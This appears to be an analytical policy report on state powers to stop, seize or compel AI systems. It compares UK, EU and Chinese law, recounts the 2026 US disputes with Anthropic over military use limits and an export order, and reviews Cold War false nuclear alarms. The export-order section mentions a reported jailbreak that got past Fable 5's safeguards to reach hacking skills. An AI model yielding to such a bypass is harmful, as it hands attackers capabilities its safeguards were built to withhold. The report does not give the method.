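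On 12 October the government announced that it would look at strengthening the bill against AI risks, and that its cyber security and AI security bodies were working out how to respond to incidents involving autonomous AI agents, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). A week later it tabled an amendment on AI-related cyber incidents that left the details to later regulations and a consultation with industry, as Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objected that the clause would let ministers inspect AI developers anywhere, require tests of their models and punish those who refused. She expected 26 October to be the only real chance for either House to examine it. Her complaint about the timing seems fair, because an emergency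 power gets little scrutiny when ministers use it, and Parliament's main opportunity to examine it is while the bill is passing.

A Commons committee reported in November that Britain still lacked powers to halt unsafe AI development and deployment. It asked for a separate AI bill in the next session and a regulator that could pause training and suspend services, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The committee evidently did not expect the cyber bill to fill the gap. At the start of December, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* said that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wanted an international agreement that people must always be able to step in when AI goes wrong, and that he would chair a new cabinet committee on AI. Neither step gave ministers the power to shut down AI systems, and the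 shutdown power that Sobel and Clement-Jones wanted was still only a proposal.

### The European Commission as supervisor

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets duties for companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever the companies are based. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties through its AI Office.

The Commission usually first requests documents, such as a company's test results. If these are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, meaning one that could do serious harm across the EU, it can evaluate the model and demand access to it, including its source code. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation with a formal alert. The Commission can then tell the company to meet its legal duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may first hold talks and make the company's promises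 binding. The company normally has at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect, but the Commission can shorten that in an urgent case. The act requires a prior evaluation only for measures to reduce a systemic risk, so a lawyer could argue that the Commission may order a withdrawal without one.

The act calls these measures requests, but a company that ignores one faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. The company can challenge the decision in the EU's courts and ask them to suspend it while the case is pending.

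This is supervision because the Commission's authority comes from the company's duties as a seller and does not grow in a crisis. The act does not let the Commission claim half of Company A's chips, remove a model's restrictions or run a data centre. The Commission cannot send anyone to switch off a model, so a company willing to risk the fine could keep serving customers during the case. The act also exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

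EU member states have their own emergency laws. France, home of the AI developer Mistral, rewrote its rules in 2023 so that the cabinet can requisition people, goods and services when a threat endangers activities essential to the life of the nation. The EU's nearest equivalent to priority access is in the European Chips Act of 2023, which lets the Commission make certain factories fill urgent orders first during a declared chip shortage. The Act does not cover the data centres that use the chips.

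### Mobilization in China

China's National Defence Mobilization Law of 2010 applies when a threat to the country's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity or security leads the state to mobilize. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the legislature's permanent body, decides whether to mobilize. If a direct threat requires an immediate response, the State Council (the central government) and the Central Military Commission can take measures at once and report to the Standing Committee at the same time.

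When state reserves cannot meet the need in time, governments at county level and above may requisition civilian resources. The law defines these as facilities, equipment, sites and other materials that organizations or individuals use for production, services or daily life. A military unit states what it needs, and the local government takes the property and gives the owner a receipt. The owner must comply, and the government must return the property after use and pay for loss or damage. The exemptions cover homes, household necessities, nurseries and care homes, but not data centres.

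The law does not mention AI computing. Its definition plainly covers buildings and chips, but it is less clear that a file of model weights counts as "material". Local governments can also arrange for requisitioned property to be converted for military use. The drafters probably had ships and trucks in mind, but officials could argue that retraining a model is also a conversion. The law also authorizes controls on telecommunications and information networks, which could support a stop order. It can require most working-age adults to perform defence service, so a government could compel the operators to work as well as take their machines.

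China has announced no mobilization under the law, and no public case shows how officials would apply it to an AI company. They would probably use other laws first. The Emergency Response Law allows requisition in disasters and public safety crises without mobilization, and rules from 2023 let regulators suspend a generative AI service that breaks the law and refuses to correct the problem. State-owned telecom companies also run many of China's large data centres, and the government can give these companies instructions as their owner. An AI company that depends on official goodwill may comply without a formal order.

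### The regimes compared

| | Civil Contingencies Act | Sobel's amendment (proposed) | EU AI Act | Chinese mobilization law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The King in Council, or a senior minister if that would take too long | A secretary of state, once regulations are in place | The European Commission | The Standing Committee; in a direct threat, the State Council and Central Military Commission |
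| On what finding | An emergency, urgent need and inadequate existing law | A compromised network, AI involvement and catastrophic risk | A breach of duties or a systemic risk | A threat to sovereignty, unity, territory or security |
| How fast | Hours | Hours, if operators have prepared | Usually weeks or months | Probably hours in a direct threat |
| Who reviews | Both Houses within seven days of receiving the regulations; courts | Parliament receives a report within seven days but has no required vote; High Court | EU courts | The Standing Committee; courts do not hear challenges to acts of national defence |
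| When it ends | After 30 days at most, unless ministers make new regulations | No fixed limit; the operator must first complete a review | When the Commission or a court lifts the measure | No fixed limit; property goes back after use |
| Commands covered | All four | Stop order | Stop order, within the EU market | Priority access, stop order and takeover; lifting restrictions is uncertain |

The broadest British power has the firmest time limit, whereas Sobel's much narrower clause has none. A minister who wanted to keep a model switched off for longer than a month would therefore have reason to prefer Sobel's clause.

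All of these governments have less power over systems located abroad. Britain has no frontier developer, as Smith points out, and depends on American and Chinese models. The British government could use regulations to seize a server hall near London, but not a model that serves British users from Virginia. Mark Boost, head of the British cloud company Civo, told ITPro that this dependence gives foreign powers and companies "an effective kill switch" over British infrastructure. Civo sells a domestic alternative, so he has a reason to stress the danger, but American export controls already limit what some foreign customers can buy.

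## Two orders to an AI company in 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from two of Anthropic's AI models, and by the end of that evening nobody in Britain or the United States could use them. Fifteen weeks earlier, President Trump had told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to lift two limits on military use. Both orders took effect within hours, although no official had declared an AI emergency on either occasion. Court papers and news reports document both almost day by day.

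### The demand for "any lawful use"

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 and consistently praised it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Department of War's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for Top Secret work. In July 2025 the department signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

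That autumn the two sides began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, one of the department's AI platforms. The department asked Anthropic to drop all its limits and accept a clause that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. From December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded drafts with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

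On 9 January 2026 Hegseth made the demand a general rule. In his memorandum on AI strategy, he told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. The instruction came under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". After that, Michael would probably have found it hard to grant Anthropic an exception without reopening the terms for its competitors.

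The argument then went public, though the private emails stayed polite. In an essay published in January, Amodei called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and he discussed the subject with the New York Times on 12 February. Hegseth said the department would not use models that "won't allow you to fight wars".

### From ultimatum to ban

Hegseth met Amodei on Tuesday 24 February. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, described the meeting to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, and the government did not dispute her account. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He added that none of his many other suppliers had raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday to accept "all lawful uses". If it did not, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, a label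 for suppliers who might tamper with government systems, and cut it off from the department's partners and every other agency. Alternatively, Hegseth might use the DPA to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the government wants a supply chain risk out of its systems but uses the DPA to get something it needs. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case in California, took the combination as a sign that nobody at the department really feared sabotage. Her inference may be too quick, because an official can need a product and still distrust its maker. But Hegseth had just said he could buy elsewhere, which weakens the case for compulsion.

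Amodei refused in a public statement on Thursday, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give the access Hegseth wanted. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to any particular operation.

At 3.47 p.m. on Friday, before the deadline, Trump posted an order on Truth Social for every agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology. The Department of War and other heavy users got six months to stop. If the company was unhelpful during that time, he threatened to make it comply, with "major civil and criminal consequences to follow". A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X. He added that no company that did business with the American military could do any business with Anthropic, and he called the decision final. Read literally, this would have barred military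 suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

Officials acted on the posts at once. State Department staff were told, on the president's authority, to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP". The next day the agency that regulates nuclear power plants turned down a pending request to use Claude. On Monday the agency responsible for nuclear weapons told its teams to pause any work using the model. Lawfare, a website on national security law, observed that the administration had apparently dropped the DPA threat in favour of the ban. As a result, no court has had to decide whether the act can force an AI company to lift its limits.

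### Who should set the limits

The department starts by arguing that the president and Congress, who are accountable to voters, decide what the armed forces may do, and that a supplier that adds its own bans takes part of that decision away from them. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

Michael's more practical argument was that a commander who plans around a tool needs to know that it will work, and he doubted that Claude would. He pointed to Anthropic's suggestion that the department call the company for exceptions, and to an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Michael wrote that the executive's question raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Press reports that Anthropic gave the appeals court identified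 the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, and the contractor as Palantir, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei had told the department before the ban that Anthropic did not object to this use of Claude, and the government does not dispute that he did.

Anthropic defended its two limits on different grounds. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons without a person in control, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. This is an engineering judgement that the company that trained the model is well placed to make. The argument about surveillance is more political. Amodei wrote that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address", so a promise to stay within the law would protect Americans less than it seems. The department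 can fairly answer that Congress, not a supplier, should close gaps in the law. But until Congress does, "all lawful uses" includes any surveillance that those gaps leave legal.

The department's argument is a good reason for it to buy from another supplier. Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch, and Judge Lin agreed that it was free to do so. But the argument is not a reason why the agency that oversees housing finance had to stop using Claude, or why the bakery should. In court, the government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

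### The four-page memorandum

Hegseth announced the designation on a Friday, and Michael finished the document that justified it the following Monday. Hegseth signed the formal decision on Tuesday 3 March, and Anthropic received a letter the next day. The department's chief information officer then issued the 180-day removal order.

Hegseth relied on two laws that use the term "supply chain risk". Congress passed the first, section 3252 of the military code, in 2010 because it worried about counterfeit parts and malicious code. It applies where an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a sensitive system. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, applies where "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Under either law, the department can exclude a supplier, even one that sells only through a contractor.

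Judge Lin found that the department had skipped most of the checks in the 2010 law and its own rules. The rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was still negotiating the contract with Anthropic. The law requires the secretary to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but none of Hegseth's six identical letters to congressional committees discussed an alternative. On the morning of 4 March, two days after describing Anthropic as an "unacceptable national security threat", Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the contract.

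His main fear was that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a battle. Anthropic could not have done this because it has no access to the copies it delivers. Michael raised the same fear in a court declaration on 17 March. After Anthropic's lawyers answered it, his next declaration, a week later, dealt only with the risk that a future version might contain hidden changes. The government's lawyers later told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that real-time access was not the department's "true concern".

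Three weeks of outside scrutiny discredited the claim that sounded most urgent. Judge Lin thought Anthropic could have readily corrected the error if the department had shown it the memorandum before acting on it. The concern about future versions is more serious, since nobody can tell everything a model will do by reading its weights. But the department tests each new version and decides when to install it, so it has time to ask the supplier questions.

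### Two lawsuits

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the 2018 act requires challenges under it to go directly to a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit in Washington. The company brought its other claims, including its challenge to the president's ban, in California.

Judge Lin ruled first, on 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued and 27 days after the ban. She issued a preliminary injunction, which suspends a government measure until the court decides the case. The department could still stop buying Claude by ordinary means. PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* reported that the administration then removed the labels and allowed government employees and contractors to keep using Claude. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency ruling.

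On 8 April, however, the appeals court in Washington left the designation under the 2018 act in force, though it agreed to hear the case quickly. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing the department's supply of AI "during an active military conflict". Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quoted Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, who called the order "a resounding victory for military readiness". After the order, civilian agencies could use Claude, while the Department of War could continue removing it.

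Other officials were meanwhile asking for more of Anthropic's technology. On 7 April the company announced Mythos, a new model for finding and fixing weaknesses in software. According to press reports in the California record, the National Security Agency, part of the Department of War, began deploying it that month. Amodei discussed further work with senior White House officials on 17 April.

The docket in Washington lists many outside briefs supporting Anthropic, from groups that included former judges, retired officers and Catholic theologians. Rozenshtein also filed one supporting the company. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute filed the only one for the government. Whitford (2026), in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*, reported that Judge Karen Henderson called the department's actions "spectacular overreach" at the hearing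 in May.

Judge Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August, without a trial because the parties agreed on the essential facts. She held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech, had denied it a chance to respond, and had stretched the 2010 law to cover a company that openly insisted on its contract terms. At a hearing that summer, she had asked whether the government could end a contract purely to stop criticism of the president, and its lawyer would not answer yes or no. But she found that Anthropic, which cited the steel seizure case, had not shown that Trump lacked the authority to order all agencies to drop a supplier. A president who issued the same order for a less personal motive, and gave the company a chance to respond first, might therefore win.

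On 25 September the appeals court upheld the designation under the 2018 act by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the decision depended on the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and the majority held that this manipulates the way the product works, whatever the company's motives. The judges did not dispute Lin's reading of the 2010 law, which they considered narrower than the 2018 act. Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" appears beside "sabotage" and "maliciously" and so refers to deliberate deception, which means the law does not cover a contractor that states its restrictions openly and enforces them.

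The two courts also disagreed about why the government had acted. Lin pointed out that the ban came a day after Amodei's public statement, and that Michael had written of an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The appeals court replied that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment, and that the department had kept negotiating. The timing doesn't settle the question, because Amodei refused the contract and criticized the government in the same document. Hegseth's threat on 24 February supports the appeals court's view, because it depended only on the contract term, but Michael's memorandum listed the company's publicity among the reasons it was a risk, which supports Lin's.

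They also disagreed about urgency. Lin saw none, and held that the department should have told Anthropic its reasons and heard the reply before acting. The majority in Washington thought the need for speed justified hearing the company afterwards. The department had sent its supporting documents on 19 March, Anthropic had answered, and Hegseth had refused on 3 June to change his mind. But Hegseth had publicly called the decision final in February, so Anthropic was asking him to reverse a position he had already committed to. Lin's argument about time is also stronger, because a department that allows itself 180 days to remove a product can usually give its supplier a week to respond.

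Claude was in many contractors' products, and the appeals court majority's strongest practical point was that checking each use separately would have meant "delay, expense, and uncertainty". The judges accepted that Hegseth could prefer a complete break. It is unclear how far the department had got with this by then. The 180 days had run out at the start of September, but the government's lawyers had told Lin that Anthropic's federal contracts were still in place.

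The ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the government, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) noted. But its reasoning could apply well beyond Anthropic. Every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and National Law Review warns that the department could even apply the supply chain risk label to a software firm that cuts off customers who do not pay. Henderson predicted that the next AI supplier would have to accept the secretary's terms or risk the same designation. If the government can make that threat, it may not need the DPA to get companies to lift restrictions.

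On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that covers every contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of wide importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected it to grant the rehearing because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

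The dispute may have cost Anthropic less money than it had feared. More than a hundred business customers asked about the ban, and the company estimated that the measures, if they stood, would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Investors still valued it at more than $900 billion after the exclusion. By the autumn, Hegseth had other AI suppliers but had not obtained Claude without the two limits.

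### An export order on a Friday evening

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5.21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). It covered the company's two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mythos 5 has powerful hacking skills. Fable 5 is a version for general use, with added safeguards that block access to those skills.

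The letter barred every foreign national from both models, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own noncitizen employees. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described the order as requiring American approval before a foreign national used the models. The order was therefore a licensing rule in form, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, could have approved some users and refused others.

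Anthropic disabled both models for everyone late that evening. Kahn's report appeared at 12.25 a.m., so the shutdown took seven hours at most. The company argued the scope of the order left it no choice. An AI company generally knows a customer's payment details and internet address, but neither shows citizenship. A single business account may also serve thousands of employees of many nationalities. Anthropic said the order affected a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and it could not have checked their citizenship that Friday night. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

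Such letters can take effect immediately. The department does not need to threaten prosecution explicitly, because a person who wilfully breaks export control law can go to prison for up to 20 years. An executive who kept the models running for Americans would have risked that some of the users were foreigners.

The rule about employees may have been the most awkward part of the order. Switching off the public service did not satisfy it, because a foreign engineer testing Fable 5 in Anthropic's own offices would also have been using the model. If the people who knew the model's safeguards best were not citizens, the order kept them from repairing the fault that had prompted it. Export rules normally treat permanent residents like citizens, but the government did not publish the letter, so outsiders could not tell whether the order did the same.

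The government's reasons are known mainly through Anthropic. The company said that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, but that officials told it separately that they had learned of a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow, that it unlocked Mythos's hacking skills in only one instance, and that it could draw similar help from other public models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It warned that applying the same standard to all developers would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

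Anthropic had a strong incentive to call the fault small, because it had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public earlier that month. If officials knew of a broader jailbreak, they had a good argument for cutting off access before attackers learned of it. But a ban on foreigners was an odd remedy, because American criminals could have used the same trick, and neither side disclosed any requirement that Anthropic fix the fault before serving Americans. The most likely explanation is that export control was the fastest power available and let the department act without giving public reasons.

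Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identified the Export Control Reform Act, also used for the 2022 letter to Nvidia, as the letter's most likely legal basis. The act allows such private letters for activities that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. Earlier letters usually concerned particular customers in China, but the letter to Anthropic applied to non-Americans everywhere, a scope that Just Security called unprecedented. If the letter relied on the provision about weapons of mass destruction, the provision fit poorly, because the danger officials described was hacking.

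Bloomberg Law also questioned whether export control laws cover the use of a model that stays on Anthropic's machines. A court might have accepted that Congress intended them to, but until it ruled, a company in Anthropic's position would have had to keep its models offline or risk prosecution.

The policy also drew outside criticism. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, called the order "simply cartoonish" coming from a government that wanted to sell advanced AI chips to China. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, thought it would persuade Chinese-born researchers at American companies to go home. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, was less sympathetic to Anthropic. He argued that companies that describe their products as weapons should expect governments to believe them. Anthropic had held back the first version of Mythos as too dangerous for general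 release.

Anthropic said that officials should be able to block unsafe models through a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence. Just Security came to a similar view, arguing that as long as the administration rejects general safety rules for AI, the Commerce Department may have no tool except private letters to one company at a time.

Access returned after about 18 days. Anthropic had waited almost exactly that long for its first court order in March, so even a successful lawsuit might not have restored access sooner.

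### The two orders compared

| | The Pentagon's demand and the ban | The Commerce letter |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of command | Removal of use restrictions; after the refusal, a stop order for the government's own use | In form, a licence rule for foreign users; in effect, a stop order for everyone |
| Time from order to effect | Anthropic never met the demand; some agencies blocked Claude within hours of the ban, and the department allowed up to 180 days | Seven hours at most |
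| Reasons disclosed | Angry public posts at once; the memorandum only after Anthropic sued | No details in the letter; officials gave a reason privately |
| Outside review before | None | No public review |
| Outside review after | An injunction 27 days after the ban; fuller rulings after six and seven months | Little room for a lawsuit under export control law; access returned after about 18 days |
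| What operators had to do | Nothing to the running model; government IT staff had to block and remove it | Switch off two models for all users; foreign staff also lost permission to use them |

The government stopped a model in one evening but failed to get two restrictions lifted in several months, partly because lifting them required more from the company. An executive who fears prosecution can carry out an order to end a service with one instruction. To lift a restriction, the company has to sign a new contract and perhaps train a new model, and it can refuse at each step. This would probably be true of other AI companies too, though one that cared less about the restrictions would have signed.

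OpenAI did sign an agreement with the department, and announced it within hours of the ban on Anthropic. The best-documented case is Anthropic's refusal. Cases in which a company agrees privately are less visible, so it is impossible to estimate from Anthropic's experience how often a private phone call is enough to get a company to comply.

Both orders also involved the same company and administration, which by June had been in court against each other for three months. Some observers saw the Commerce letter as further punishment, and others as genuine alarm about security. Without a second company or president to compare, nobody can separate how American government handles AI from how this government handled Anthropic. The June case does show that an official could stop a model for every American user by regulating foreign users, even though American statutes contain no clear power to stop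 it for Americans directly.

Both cases also differed from an emergency such as the attack on the grid because nobody needed AI to deal with a disaster already under way. In February the two sides had been negotiating for months, and Hegseth himself chose the deadline of 5 p.m. on Friday. In June the officials may have believed that every hour counted, but they did not declare an emergency or publicly explain what would happen if they waited. During a disaster, leaders might take more legal risks, and companies might give in sooner.

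The two cases are least informative about how engineers behave under pressure. Anthropic's executives rejected the Pentagon's demand before any operator had to change a filter or retrain a model. The Commerce letter required operators only to switch something off, and Ball speculated that some safety-minded employees might welcome the order because it could slow AI development. An order to remove a safeguard that operators considered necessary would have been a much harder test.

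Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief in Washington supporting a competitor. In California, 38 people from major AI companies told Judge Lin that the government's measures would discourage "professional debate" among the people who best understand how AI could go catastrophically wrong. If they are right, a leader who punishes one company for objecting will hear fewer warnings from other companies.

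## Earlier crises in which governments relied on computers

The two orders to Anthropic provide little evidence of how officials act when their main evidence of a disaster is computer output. Several times during the Cold War, officers in that position had only minutes to decide whether a nuclear attack had begun. In the early 1980s the KGB, the Soviet security service, used a computer model to estimate how close war was. Chile's government used a telex network to keep food and fuel moving during a strike in 1972. In March 2020 the United States pooled its supercomputers to study Covid-19.

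### The minutes a president has

Only the president can authorize the use of American nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service traces this authority to the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. Presidents can ask senior officers for advice, but they do not need anyone's agreement, and the officers must then pass on the order and carry it out. The law requires officers to obey only legal orders, as the Council on Foreign Relations notes, so a general could refuse a plainly unlawful one. The crew that launches a missile can hardly make that judgement, because it receives only a short coded message with no reasons given.

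Planners designed this arrangement for an attack with little warning. A missile from the Soviet Union would have taken about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast much less. In that time, officers had to detect the launch, decide whether it was real, reach the president and send out any order. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021) reports an estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information, review the options and decide. If the president fires before the enemy's missiles land, which is called launching on warning, the only evidence of an attack is what sensors and computers have reported.

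In a proposal published by NTI, a group that works to reduce nuclear risks, former energy secretary Ernest Moniz and former senator Sam Nunn object that these procedures favour "speed over consultation and deliberation". Defenders of the present system answer, correctly, that enough American weapons would survive an attack for the president to wait, and that no rule requires a launch on warning. But a president who hears that the land-based missiles will be gone in eight minutes may not feel free to wait. George W. Bush warned as a candidate that keeping so many weapons on high alert was risky, and Barack Obama called for less reliance on quick launches. Neither changed the policy in office, according to the National Security Archive (2019), a research institute that publishes declassified documents.

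### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

In the American warning system of that time, satellites detected the heat of a missile's engine and ground radars then tracked the missile. Computers at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command in Colorado, analysed the data and sent the results to three other command posts, including one in the Pentagon and one at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. The satellites and some of the radars also sent data directly to all four posts. An officer at SAC could therefore compare NORAD's results with the direct feed, which a fault in NORAD's computers would not affect.

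When the data looked threatening, officers at the command posts conferred by telephone. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators, describes three levels of conference. Duty officers began with a missile display conference. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president. In the 18 months to June 1980, officers held 147 display conferences about possible threats to North America and four threat assessment conferences, but they had never held a missile attack conference.

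One of the four came at 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, after a West Coast radar indicated "with high confidence" that a submarine had fired a missile, apparently towards the sea off Oregon. William Odom, the military assistant to President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, was on the call. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told his boss that the rules technically required the Pentagon's duty officer to bring in the defence secretary. The officer considered doing so but held back because no second radar had confirmed the track, and then the predicted moment of impact passed. The radar had detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit. Odom called it "a very chilling experience" to wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes.

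On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass attack that included more than 200 submarine-launched missiles. Staff had been testing software on the same computers that handled real warnings, and a simulated attack had got into the live display. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explained the episode to President Carter in a memorandum, which Odom forwarded to the White House (Odom 1979, *NORAD False Alarm*). Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. A threat assessment conference judged the attack false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, perhaps because it counts from the moment the test data appeared.

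By then ten fighters had taken off, and the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war had left without him. Kimball (2019) writes in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* that American bombers and missiles went on full alert, whereas Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated. Brown was defending his own department, but he was writing within two weeks of the event to a president who could check his account.

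The best-known story about the November alarm probably gets at least the time wrong. Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary, wrote that Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at 3 a.m. and reported first 250 missiles and then 2,200. In his account, Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when Odom rang again to say that other sensors showed nothing. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) repeats the story, but the alarm came during morning working hours. Gates may have confused it with the alarm of the following June, which came at night.

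At 2.26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at the US Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC's officers telephoned NORAD, where nobody could see any launches, but SAC's duty controller still ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The display cleared, and the crews shut the engines down. Then it showed missiles launched from Soviet territory, while the Pentagon's screens showed a different attack. All these false warnings came through a circuit at NORAD rather than from the sensors.

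Officers at every post concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce and each post received different numbers. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference mainly to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But the conference triggered a standard precaution, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. Hart and Goldwater described "an air of confusion" after officers had identified the error, and asked whether the same people could have handled a real attack that followed a burst of false data.

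The fault was in a device that packed NORAD's results into messages for the other posts. To test the lines, it sent a constant stream of messages in the same format as an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent chip turned some zeros into twos, so "000" could become "002" or "200". NORAD's staff could not see the mistake because they had no display of what they were sending. To find the fault, they ran the system again in the same configuration, still connected to the other posts. On 6 June the error came back, and SAC's crews started their engines a second time.

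GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit office, describes the repairs. The Air Force spent $16 million on a separate site for testing software. NORAD changed the format of the test messages and installed a display of its outgoing warnings. SAC also told its duty officers to check NORAD's data against the direct feed, under most conditions, before alerting the crews. That check takes seconds and would have kept the bomber crews in their barracks on 3 June.

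Hart and Goldwater concluded that the country had come nowhere near launching its weapons in June, because trained people had judged the data at every step. In 1985 the GAO told Congress that forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both can be right, since the senators were writing about launching missiles and the auditors about preparing to launch them. The political scientist Scott Sagan is more critical. He argues that officers might have been more inclined to believe their screens in a tense week, or if the Soviet Union had happened to test a missile during the alarm. He also thinks that officials blamed a cheap chip to avoid asking why they had designed a system that the chip could disrupt.

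The senators complained that upgrades took five to seven years because NORAD had to buy missile-warning computers under the same rules as payroll computers, and they asked Congress to waive those rules. The GAO found no link between the rules and the false alarms. The purchasing stage for NORAD's main system had taken the normal 34 months. The years of delay came afterwards, from divided management and from an order to use standard computers that were too weak for the job, which NORAD would have received sooner if the reviews had been skipped.

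People in Moscow also read about the alarms. After the November incident, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". American officials sent a reply that one State Department adviser considered gratuitously insulting. Reporters later asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see American bombers starting their engines and raise their own alert. An official could say only that he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good.

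### A Soviet officer doubts his screen

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow that received data from Soviet warning satellites. His screen showed a missile launch from an American base, then four more, and gave the warning the highest reliability rating. Petrov had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. Ground radars could not have detected the missiles for about another 15 minutes.

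Petrov reported the alert as a false alarm. He later said he had thought it about equally likely to be real or false. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he did not trust the new satellite system. No missiles arrived. Investigators blamed the alert on sunlight reflected off high clouds into the satellite's sensors.

Petrov was an engineer who had helped write the instructions for the system. He believed that the career soldiers who usually held his post might have passed the warning on as real. His superiors reprimanded him for failing to keep up the duty log. He could not have launched anything himself, and more senior officers might also have doubted the warning, so it is an exaggeration to say that he single-handedly prevented a nuclear war. Most of what outsiders know about that night comes from interviews he gave years later. The Pentagon's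 duty officer had made a similar choice in October 1979. Both men understood their instruments well enough to distrust a high-confidence reading, and they waited when the rules told them to raise the alarm.

### Two keys, coded locks and advance permission

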